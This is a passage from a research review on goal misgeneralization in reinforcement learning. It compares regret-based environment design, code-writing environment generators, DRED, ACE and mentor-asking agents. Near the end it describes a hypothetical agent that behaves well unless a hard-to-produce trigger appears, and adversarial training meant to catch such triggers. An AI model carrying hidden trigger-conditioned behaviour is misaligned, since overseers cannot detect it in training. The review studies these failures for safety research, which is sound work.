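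The estimate depends on the agent having done well on the level at least once. Suppose a perfect run on a level with three chests earns 2.9, while the agent has never earned more than 1 and now averages 1. Its true regret is 1.9, but the estimate is 0. On a level with ten chests, the agent once earned 2.9 and now averages 2.5, so the estimate is 0.4. The adversary will choose the level with ten chests, even though the agent has much more to learn on the one with three chests.

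Abdel Sadek and colleagues think something like this happened. Chests are much rarer on distinguishing levels, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. The signal may also be weak. At a discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour to collect useless keys lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%, unless the agent runs out of time. This problem seems to have affected ACCEL more than simple replay because ACCEL's edits multiply whichever levels have high estimates, including the wrong ones.

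In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with skills. They added a key and a locked door to a standard maze game. In most random mazes the agent can reach the goal without using either, but in a few the door blocks the way. With either of two standard regret estimates, one of which relies on the best return so far, replay did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. It did much better with the paper's new estimate, which is high when the agent's predicted return rises during an attempt and then falls, suggesting that the agent passed up something better.

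The new estimate might not solve the problem of proxy goals, which Mead and colleagues didn't study. It can be too high for impossible levels, so they set it to zero on any level that the agent has never solved. An agent that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so that maze would score zero, the same as a maze where walls seal off the cheese. Learnability is also zero on a level that the agent never solves. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which applies regret-based replay to language models that solve reasoning problems, likewise assigns zero to problems that the model fails on every attempt.

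Agents usually act with some randomness, so they sometimes reach the cheese by accident. This is probably why the best-return estimate worked reasonably well in Cheese in the Corner. But an agent that pursues its proxy more reliably will have fewer such accidents, which makes it harder to distinguish a wrong goal from an impossible level using any estimate based on the agent's own successes.

An independent measure of the best return would avoid this, but outside simple mazes it takes a lot of computation. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses FARR, which trains a new policy for each level to find out what return is possible. With limited computing power, making these estimates more accurate reduces the number of levels that can be scored. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a separate network to estimate the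 best return, as in PAIRED, where the designer compares two agents. But if the second agent trains on the same levels, it might learn the same proxy. Both agents would then run to the corner, and the gap between their scores would be zero.

### Why the adversary doesn't simply look for low returns

Training on the levels with the lowest returns is not a substitute for estimating regret. An agent that pursues a proxy earns little on distinguishing levels, but impossible levels have the lowest returns of all. If Θ contains one maze in which walls seal off the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero. All policies are then equally good by this measure, including the one that runs to the corner.

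Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by replacing the regret estimate in replay and ACCEL with the negative of the agent's latest return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most values of α. Of the mazes the generators produce, only about 18% are unsolvable when the cheese is in the corner and 7% when it can be anywhere. The unsolvable share of stored mazes fell as distinguishing levels became more common, but only to about 50%.

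The resulting agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels. The researchers suspect that the agents hardly ever received a reward and so had nothing to learn from. The same methods quickly removed unsolvable mazes from the store when regret was the score.

### When the agent can't tell levels apart

Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in, but many agents see only part of their surroundings. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how this limited view can stop regret-based training from making progress.

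Beukman and colleagues give an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The agent earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best policy for each maze earns 1, but an agent that has to guess earns 0 on average. Its regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it. The level space Θ also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. An adversary looking for the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes and neglect the ordinary ones, where the agent could still improve. They call this *regret stagnation*.

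The same effect could allow a proxy goal to persist. Suppose the agent guesses in the T-mazes and runs to the corner in the ordinary mazes, wherever the cheese is. Its worst-case regret is 1, because of the T-mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes but seeks the cheese in the ordinary mazes also has a worst-case regret of 1, so minimizing worst-case regret does not favor the second agent over the first.

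Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of Theorem 2 for such cases. The agent may fall short by up to ε plus a gap, which is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the unavoidable regret on the deployment levels. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. No policy can lose more than 0.9 on those mazes, so every policy satisfies the bound.

Beukman and colleagues propose minimizing regret in stages. The first stage finds a policy with the lowest worst-case regret over all levels. The next stage fixes that policy's behavior in every situation that could arise on the levels the adversary chose, then minimizes worst-case regret over the remaining levels. Later stages repeat this process on the levels still left. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never raises the highest regret on the remaining levels.

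ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, was tested in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The adversary decides whether to show the agent the correct lever, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large when the answer is hidden. Ordinary regret-based replay trained almost entirely on levels with the answer hidden. On those levels, agents trained with either method found the correct lever about 1 time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly, while the agent from ordinary replay did little better than chance.

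Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could repair their guarantee, but they didn't test one. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a given sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is easy to compute in small games but often impractical elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues built their tests to include unavoidable regret, and they note that unavoidable regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing estimates of regret are imprecise. More accurate estimates, which would help in Keys and Chests, could therefore make stagnation more common.

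## The view that generators written in code remove the limit

The zero-regret proof applies to any parameter space that contains no distinguishing level. Supporters of code-writing generators accept the proof and want a different space. They argue that as long as a person decides in advance what may vary, that decision limits everything an agent can learn. They would have a program write the environments instead, so that it could turn the maze into a building, or move the cheese even if nobody had made its position a parameter. Their main aim is to keep agents learning new skills, but the argument also applies to proxy goals.

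### From obstacle courses to Darwin completeness

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed building an algorithm that produces general AI largely by itself. It would have to learn network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments, and Clune considered the environments the hardest and least studied of the three. No amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the board and the rules never change.

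Clune made the same objection to a system he had helped to build. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a growing population of obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, each paired with its own agent. POET randomly changes existing courses and keeps the new ones that are neither too hard nor too easy. It also moves an agent to another course if it does better there than the current one. The courses vary in stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness, each up to a set maximum. The reward for each time step is always

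130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in hull angle − 0.00035 × motor torque,

or −100 if the walker falls. Clune pointed out that no setting of these parameters could produce a door, a tire swing, a swimming world or a game of chess.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the original POET's obstacle parameters with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the ground height there. Evolution gradually adds neurons and connections, so the terrain can keep getting more intricate. In theory, the network can describe any landscape at any resolution. The researchers counted the new courses that each version created and eventually solved. The count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations for the original version but was still rising at 60,000 for the enhanced one.

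But "any landscape" doesn't include tunnels or overhangs, because the network gives only one height for each position. The walker still earns reward for moving from left to right, and there is no coin to place. A space can therefore contain infinitely many levels without containing one that separates "go right" from "fetch the coin". Wang and colleagues expected that obstacle courses would eventually run out of new challenges.

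Enhanced POET's measure of novelty may be more useful against proxies than its terrain. It treats a course as novel if the existing agents rank in an unusual order on it. A maze with the cheese away from the corner would count as novel, because an agent that seeks cheese would move ahead of one that runs to the corner. Nobody would have to list the cheese's position as a feature. But the population would need to include both kinds of agent, because if every agent ran to the corner, they would all fail and their order would reveal little.

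Clune's own answer was an encoding that can create any possible learning environment, which he called *Darwin complete*. The name alludes to Turing completeness, the ability of a computer or programming language to carry out any computation, and to the environments that made Darwinian evolution successful. He suggested generating environments with neural networks, since recurrent networks are Turing complete. In one of the early results, which were far more modest, a network generated images that taught another network to recognize handwritten digits four times faster than real examples did, although the images were unrecognizable to people. Clune warned that a Darwin-complete encoding might be too expressive to search, and suggested narrowing the space by keeping all environments inside a physics simulator.

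### How OMNI-EPIC writes an environment

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate environments by writing Python code. They write that the system "could potentially create any computable environment" because Python is Turing complete. The language model also makes the search more manageable, because its training on human text lets it generate sensible tasks that people would find worthwhile instead of random programs.

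The system works in a loop:

1. **Task archive.** The archive stores each task as an English description and a program, and includes tasks that agents failed to learn. It starts with three descriptions written by the researchers.
2. **Task generator.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the ones most similar to it. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
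3. **Environment code.** A language model turns the description into a program with four main functions. *Reset* puts the robot and the objects in their starting positions, *step* advances the simulated world, *reward* returns a number, and *terminated* decides whether the attempt is over.
4. **Repair.** If the code doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. After that, the system drops the task.
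5. **Interestingness check.** A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little.
6. **Training.** A reinforcement-learning agent practices the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has already solved. The agent controls a small wheeled robot that can drive, turn and jump.
7. **Success check.** Another function written by the language model decides whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the task joins the archive. If not, the model revises the environment, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward. After a set number of failures, the task enters the archive as a failed one.

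In POET, a person wrote the reward function once and the system varied the terrain, while OMNI-EPIC writes a new world and reward function for every task.

### What OMNI-EPIC produced in 2024

Training an agent on every task is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran the loop for 200 iterations and assumed that agents could learn every task it produced. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but the system later added moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. Its tasks included kicking a ball into a goal, delivering objects and crossing difficult terrain. In one group of tasks, the robot had to fetch an object and bring it back, whether outdoors, through connected rooms, or between two levels joined by a ramp. The run showed that the system could generate new kinds of tasks, but it did not test whether agents could learn them.

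Five shorter runs included real training. In the one the paper shows in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the interestingness check rejected one more. The system built on earlier results. After agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, it combined the two into one task, and an agent learned that task as well. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

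Faldor and colleagues also compared the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one that did not judge whether tasks were interesting. They converted each task's description and code into a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into cells, and counted the cells that contained a task. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version.

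This is good evidence of variety, but perhaps not the kind that exposes a proxy. Two maze programs that differ only in where they put the cheese have almost identical text and would probably land in the same cell. For an agent that runs to the corner, that difference matters more than the difference between a maze and a soccer field. Faldor and colleagues give kicking a ball into a goal "at slightly different positions" as an example of uninteresting variety.

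### Whether the limit disappears

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC was not Darwin complete, mainly because it wrote environments for only one physics simulator, PyBullet. They suggest letting it write any code, including code that modifies existing simulators or creates new ones. They say this would require more capable models.

Even without that restriction, a generator would not produce everything it can express. CoinRun's generator is a program in a general-purpose language, and its programmers could have made it put the coin in the middle of a level, but they didn't. Turing completeness guarantees that a program for the corrective level exists, so the level is in the space, but the generator may still draw it rarely or never. Unless its sampling method cuts off unlikely words, a language model gives almost any program at least a tiny probability, so the practical problem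 is usually a very small α.

In one of OMNI-EPIC's own programs, a robot has to clear a construction site by putting bricks, metal scraps and wooden planks into separate bins. The program randomizes the positions of the 15 pieces of debris, but it always puts the three bins in the same places along one side and starts the robot at the same spot. The description specifies labeled bins, but the code creates three identical gray boxes, so an agent could tell the brick bin from the others only by its location. "Put bricks in the brick bin" and "take bricks to that end of the row" therefore require the same behavior on every level the program can produce. This task comes from the run without training, so nobody knows what an agent would have learned from it. In another generated task, a search and rescue in a two-story building, the description states that the target's location is "fixed for now".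 In both tasks, the language model fixed the goal's location, as CoinRun's designers did, and it makes this kind of choice again with every program it writes.

A truly Darwin-complete space would create the opposite problem, because it would contain pairs of mazes that look identical to the agent but have cheese worth 1 in one and −1 in the other. As with the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, no policy can be the best in both. The lowest worst-case regret is 0.5, which an agent achieves by taking the cheese half the time. Minimizing worst-case regret over every possible environment would therefore not produce an agent that reliably seeks cheese. To break a proxy, a generator has to change the world while keeping the true goal the same.

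Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, discusses a milder version of this problem. Suppose a self-driving car trains on many icy roads because they are difficult, and the ice is hard to see. The car may learn to drive too slowly in fair weather, when ice is rare. Jiang's solution still includes icy roads often in the curriculum, but calculates the rewards and next states as if ice were as common as it really is. This requires knowing or estimating how common ice is, and it assumes that the curriculum gives some probability to every condition the car will meet. Jiang also says the promise of UED depends on "a sufficiently expressive design space", which code-writing generators are meant to supply.

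### Generators since 2025

Language models now write code much better than they did in 2024, and several research groups use them to build training environments. *Octax* (2025) describes a seven-step process in which a language model writes arcade games at three levels of difficulty. In *AutoEnv* (2025), the user supplies a theme, and coding agents turn it into a description, a working environment and a level generator. *PlayTrain* (2026) uses a language model to write browser games in JavaScript.

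Other generators help train language models to carry out tasks on a computer. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 database-backed environments where agents learn to use software tools. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes turning real software problems into exercises that the model can attempt and a computer can check.

| Generator | What can vary | What stays fixed |
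|---|---|---|
| *Octax* | The game and its difficulty | The CHIP-8 platform on which every game runs |
| *AutoEnv* | Goals, rules, reward conditions and levels | A three-layer code structure and the tests that each environment must pass |
| *PlayTrain* | The whole game | The programming interface between game and agent |
| *Agent World Model* | The environment's code and database | The tool interface |
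| *GLM-5*, software tasks | The code repository and the problem to solve | Automated tests as the measure of success |

In AutoEnv, the coding agents write each environment's level generator, so software even decides what may vary within a game. The system then removes environments that crash or hang, checks properties such as whether the goal is reachable, and has two language models play each game. If the weaker model consistently earns more than the stronger one, the system discards the environment because its rewards are probably close to random. CoinRun with its coin always at the right-hand end would pass all these tests, because the game runs, the agent can reach the coin, and better players earn more.

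For each environment, AutoEnv's coding agents also write a function that gives the maximum possible reward, and the system uses this maximum to put scores on a common scale. If the function is accurate, it could provide the independent measure of the best return that regret-based training usually lacks.

PlayTrain makes it easier to fix a proxy that someone already suspects. Creating a variation of a game typically takes a single prompt, so a designer who worries about the coin's position could ask for a version with the coin elsewhere. But someone still has to think of that variation, because PlayTrain's automated test only checks that the game follows the interface and produces proper observations.

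### Combining code with a curriculum

Two systems from 2026 go further and choose what to write next based on how the agent is doing. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, introduces the first, DiCode. DiCode trains agents for Craftax, a large game of survival, crafting and combat. Earlier UED methods for Craftax choose among random seeds, which change only the terrain. In DiCode, a level is a program that lays out the world, gives the agent its starting equipment, adjusts the rules and sets a goal.

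After two billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 in the ordinary game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They defeated a gnome warrior in about 15% of episodes, while agents trained with the other methods never did. When the language model could choose each level's goal but not change the world, the return fell to 42.82. When it could write whole levels but had neither information about the agent's progress nor an earlier level to build on, the return was 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum. The more expressive space therefore helped only when feedback from the agent guided the choice of levels.

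The space of possible levels is still narrower than "levels written as code" suggests. The code can arrange the terrain freely, but the published interface lets it change the game's rules only through 12 numbers, such as multipliers for monsters' health and damage. Goals are combinations of achievements that already exist in Craftax. The DiCode paper acknowledges that the fixed game engine limits what the language model can invent.

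That fixed engine may help expose proxies. The rewards mostly match those of the ordinary game, apart from a bonus for completing the level's goal, so DiCode can change the world without replacing the true goal. The bonus was needed because agents otherwise collected easy rewards, such as those for eating, and ignored the level's goal. The system then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent was ignoring. Estimates of regret have the same problem when an agent pursues a proxy and never succeeds.

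*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) combines code with an adversary, so of these systems it comes closest to merging the second and third views. The language model GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies in Python. In each round, it writes several policies for the latest environment, and the system keeps the best one. The system tests every policy on every environment so far and calculates the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate. GPT-5.2 then proposes several changes to the environment, and the system keeps the version on which that mixture does worst.

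In the maze experiments, the environments gained larger grids, more walls, and locked doors with keys, but the task was always to reach the goal tile. Choosing the environment with the lowest success rate favors impossible ones, as it did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected mazes by low return. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand to check that each maze was solvable. They mention regret as a future alternative. Their policies are programs that a language model wrote, such as route planners, not networks trained on reward, so the results provide little evidence about whether a trained agent would learn a proxy in these mazes.

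### Learned world models

Some generators produce playable worlds without writing a program. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to a player's actions. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the original Genie learned from internet videos that didn't record which buttons anyone pressed. It inferred a set of actions from the videos and let users play in two-dimensional platform worlds that had no explicit game logic.

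Later versions widened the range of worlds. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) describes how Genie 2 builds larger, roughly three-dimensional spaces from a single image, while Genie 3 turns text into a world a user can explore in real time for several minutes. Genie 3 is closed, but *AlayaWorld* (2026) lists real-time alternatives with public weights, including Matrix-Game and Hunyuan-GameCraft.

In principle, such a model can vary anything that a prompt can describe and the network can draw. Genie 3 also accepts prompts for events that happen during play. But *The World is Your Canvas* (2025) points out that text alone often can't specify exactly where and when something happens, and adds reference images and drawn paths for more control. This precision matters for proxy goals because a corrective level may differ from an ordinary one only in the position of a coin.

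When a model learns to generate levels from videos, it is harder to say what stays fixed, because no one writes a list of parameters. The training videos determine some of what a designer would otherwise choose. If coins in those videos usually lay to the right of the player, the model might tend to put them there too, although nobody chose that rule or could find it in the code.

The lack of game logic also makes reward and regret harder to calculate. A maze program has a variable that records where the cheese is, but a model that only generates images does not. A person or another model has to judge from the images whether the agent succeeded, and the exact regret calculation that worked best in the cheese games is unavailable.

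*SIMA 2* (2025) reports early qualitative tests, mostly of navigation, in these worlds. SIMA 2 is an agent built on Google's Gemini model that follows instructions in video games. Its developers placed it in photorealistic cities and natural landscapes generated by Genie 3, and it could find its way to particular points of interest, although it had learned to act only in video games and research environments. Because SIMA 2 receives its goals as instructions, a designer could repeat the same instruction in many generated worlds and move the target each time. This would help to distinguish pursuit of the intended goal from a habit of going to a particular place.

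## The view that the remedy lies outside the generator

A generator that can produce any environment can also produce ones that train the agent to do the wrong thing. Some researchers therefore want new levels to stay close to the task the agent will face, even if that makes them less varied. Others accept that training will miss some of the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and try to settle the agent's goal in other ways, such as asking a person which goal was meant or having the agent call for help in unfamiliar situations.

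### Correlations worth keeping

Some regularities in a set of levels are useful facts about the task. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from the research group behind a method called DRED, gives the example of an agent that must find its way out of a cave but can see only a few tiles around it. Plants tend to grow near the exit and lava tends to lie deep inside, so a good agent searches where there are plants. An automatic designer that can put tiles anywhere might place lava beside the exit because those caves are harder. The agent would then learn to search in the wrong direction.

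The harm depends on how often this happens. Suppose that at a fork in a real cave, the exit is on the side with more plants 90% of the time, but in reversed caves only 10% of the time. If 2% of the training caves are reversed, the exit is still on the side with more plants about 88% of the time. If half are reversed, the plants don't help the agent predict where the exit is. A few reversed caves are therefore almost harmless, but a designer that keeps choosing them because the agent does badly there could destroy a useful clue.

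Jiang's proposed correction for icy roads would help if someone knew how common each kind of cave really is. According to the blog post, this is impractical for the caves, partly because the relation between plants and exit depends on the shortest path from every tile. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also treats the drift caused by an adaptive curriculum as a separate problem, in addition to the changes from the agent's own learning.

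The blog post also criticizes worst-case regret as a criterion. On a finite set of levels, an agent can memorize the best route through each one and recognize the level from its first view. It then has zero regret on every training level but has learned nothing it can use elsewhere. An agent that follows a sound general rule may do worse by this measure if some training level contains a shortcut that the rule misses. This doesn't contradict the regret theorems, which cover only the levels over which training minimized the worst case. But low worst-case regret on a few thousand stored levels is weaker evidence that an agent has learned something general than the theorems might suggest.

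### How DRED generates levels

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, propose to generate new levels by imitating a small set of real ones. Their method, data-regularised environment design, works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to compress each starting level into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the level from that list.
2. To make a new level, the method takes two starting levels, picks a point between their compressed forms and rebuilds a level from it. Over 70% of the layouts made this way were solvable.
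3. The agent plays the new level without learning from it. The level goes into a store if the agent solves it at least once and mispredicts its own return by a large enough margin.
4. The agent trains only on the starting levels at first. The method then gradually mixes in generated ones, because levels that don't fit the task do the most harm early on.

Garcin and colleagues tested this in a gridworld much like the cave. Green moss was more common near the goal, and lava, which ends the attempt, was more common farther away. The starting set had 512 levels. The tests used 2,048 new levels of the same kind, 448 edge cases with scarcer moss or denser lava, and 216 levels with nine times the area.

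| Training method | New levels solved | Edge cases solved | Larger levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| DRED with ACCEL's random edits in place of the network | 89% | 80% | 34% |
| Prioritized replay of the starting levels | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| Uniform sampling of the starting levels | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| Domain randomization | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% |

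DRED's average return on the new levels was 1.2 times that of the next best baseline, and on the harder tests it did two to three times as well. ACCEL's agents did well on the levels that ACCEL chose for them but solved only 34% of the 512 starting levels, so they had become good at a different task.

The moss may explain only part of this gap. The target levels had structured layouts from a separate algorithm, while ACCEL and domain randomization scattered walls at random, so their agents also had to cope with unfamiliar layouts. In the second row of the table, DRED with ACCEL's random edits still beat every method that lacked a mix of real and generated levels, although the imitating network did reliably better. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from continuing to train on real levels, and a designer could do that while adding some very unrealistic ones.

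### When a correlation supports a proxy

Staying close to the task also preserves any proxy that the task's own levels support. If the 512 starting levels came from CoinRun's ordinary generator, every coin would be at the right-hand end, and a network trained to imitate those levels would probably put the coin there too. The network cannot distinguish a helpful clue from a feature the agent might mistake for the goal.

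The moss was less dangerous because it was only loosely correlated with the goal. Moss grew on many tiles but only the goal tile gave a reward, so an agent that walked to the nearest moss and stopped would have earned nothing on most levels. The coin's link to the end of the level had no exceptions. A designer can therefore keep a correlation and still break the proxy, provided that the starting levels include some exceptions.

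A small sample may miss rare exceptions. If one real level in 1,000 breaks a proxy, a random set of 512 levels contains no such level about 60% of the time. DRED's third step is another obstacle because, like the regret estimate of Mead and colleagues, it rules out any generated level that the agent never solves, even if the agent fails only because of its proxy.

### Choosing between goals without new rewards

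Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct a *CoinRun* agent with levels that gave it no reward. They first trained the agent as Langosco and colleagues had. They then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it moved mostly right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each level.

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from the original training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the coin function, which supplies one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function's estimates in place of real rewards.

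Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent, which pursues the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's small lead over the baseline may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. The ACE agent's lead was more than four times as large, and it would turn back for a coin it had passed. The prudent agent needed no human choice, but pursuing both goals is awkward in CoinRun. Collecting the coin normally ends the level, so an agent pursuing both has to go to the end of the level first and then come back for the coin.

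Even the ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the score doesn't show how often it missed because it died on the way. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that mattered. Armstrong and colleagues mention DivDis, a related method for other kinds of learning that gives one network several outputs. All the outputs have to fit the labeled data, and training penalizes them if their predictions on a second, unlabeled set are related.

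That second set has to contain cases where the candidate goals differ. If the coin had also been at the end of all 50 unrewarded levels, "reach the end" and "get the coin" would have fitted every recording equally well, so ACE would have had no basis for distinguishing them. Someone still has to supply levels where the coin is not at the end. The researchers did this here by changing the generator. Langosco and colleagues had already largely fixed the problem in CoinRun with a few rewarded levels of that kind.

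ACE is more useful when new situations are easy to record but take a lot of work to judge. For instance, a robot in a new building collects plenty of video, and nobody has to score each moment. Nobody has to guess the proxy beforehand either, since the person only has to recognize the right goal when the two images appear side by side. However, if the recordings come from deployment, the agent is already acting on its ambiguous goal when it makes them.

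### Asking an expert

An agent might not need the right goal in every situation if it could notice that something has changed and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and at each time step it either acted or let the expert choose the action.

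At first the agent asked for help when it was uncertain, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability. This improved its results at every rate of asking. But most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and it rarely asked when it came across the coin. That makes sense for an agent pursuing a proxy goal, because running right had always worked, so a coin halfway along gave it no reason to hesitate.

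Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what training observations look like and flags new ones that differ. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw picture, where a coin takes up very few pixels. Asking for help at random moments did about as well as the best detector and significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

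To find out what a good rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The policy given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin, so a request rule that relies on that network can't react to a coin in the wrong place.

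The expert had learned its goal from levels that break the proxy, so the experiment still depended on such levels. A human expert would already know that the coin was the goal. But human attention is limited, and the agent would still have to ask for help at the right time.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, compared 23 methods in 19 environments and found no general rule for when to ask. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The study's version of CoinRun changes level difficulty between training and testing, so it mainly tests whether an agent asks when it lacks skill. An agent may find it harder to recognize that it is skillfully doing the wrong thing.

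Putting the expert into training can create a new proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit a set of places in the correct order. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the places in the worst possible order, the agent followed that one too.

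Theory gives a more hopeful result under strong assumptions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can act or ask a mentor at each step, where some mistakes cannot be undone. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a 99.9% chance per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, their algorithm's shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time.

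The result assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a. For some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. Everything then depends on how the agent measures distance. To a network that ignores coins, a screen with the coin on the left and one with the coin on the right could look identical. The distance would be zero, but the mentor would go left in one and right in the other. If going the wrong way is costly, no value of L satisfies the condition, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

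### Failures that are hard to trigger

Some levels are easy to describe but almost impossible to produce. In one AI safety thought experiment, a mouse seeks the cheese in every maze unless the two prime factors of RSA-2048 are written on the wall, in which case it runs to the corner. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose factors are secret. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors instantly, but finding them is extremely hard.

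Any generator that can write digits on walls has this maze in its parameter space, and the mouse's regret there is high. A search still won't find it, because every wrong pair of numbers gives zero regret, even a nearly correct one. If someone publishes the factors after deployment, the mouse may encounter them. The example is contrived, but other triggers, such as convincing evidence of an event that hasn't happened yet, could also be hard to fake in training.

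Better tools can make the search easier. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes one that helped people find mistakes made by a classifier meant to filter out generated text in which someone gets hurt. But they still had to produce an actual text that fooled the classifier, and no such tool would produce the factors of RSA-2048.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the adversary instead describes a class of inputs, such as "mazes with the correct factors on the wall", without having to produce one. The overseers then have to work out from the agent's internals what it would do there. A different version lets the adversary alter the agent's internal signals directly, as if the agent had seen the factors. An adversary that can change too much, though, can make even a harmless agent misbehave. The agent's check for the factors could also be too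 tangled for anyone to recognize.

There is some reason to think inspection could work for proxy goals. An agent can only be skillful at things training has exercised, so a competent failure has to use parts of the network that were already active on ordinary levels. Someone who understood the CoinRun agent's network well enough might have seen from the training levels alone that it was tracking the end of the level rather than the coin. Trinh and colleagues found evidence of this, but they needed levels where the coin had been moved.

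## Whether search and level editing reach the levels a space contains

Level editing can reach proxy-breaking levels that the generator never draws, but only if the edits change the feature that the training levels hold fixed. If the cheese is always in the corner in those levels, an editor that only moves walls will never produce a level with the cheese elsewhere, no matter how long it runs or how accurately it measures regret.

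### How ACCEL edits levels

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder et al.) describes ACCEL as a loop that uses a store of levels. On each pass, ACCEL randomly chooses whether to try a new level (steps 1 and 2) or work with a stored one (steps 3 to 6).

1. **Sample.** The generator draws a new level.
2. **Score.** The agent plays the level without learning from it, and ACCEL estimates the agent's regret. The level enters the store if the estimate is high enough.
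3. **Replay.** ACCEL picks a stored level, and the agent trains on it.
4. **Edit.** ACCEL makes a few random changes to a copy of that level.
5. **Rescore.** The agent plays the copy without learning from it, and ACCEL estimates regret on both the copy and the original.
6. **Keep.** Each of the two has a place in the store only if its estimate is high enough.

In the original maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms on a 15 × 15 grid and made five changes per edit. Each change could add or remove a block, or move the goal. If an agent had learned to run to a particular spot, a single edit could therefore move the goal away from it, and the agent's regret on the new maze would be high.

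When an edit put a block on top of the goal or the agent, the program kept the block and moved what was there to a random location. Even an editor that only adds and removes blocks will therefore occasionally move the goal, so someone who reads only that an editor "changes the walls" can't tell whether it could break a location proxy.

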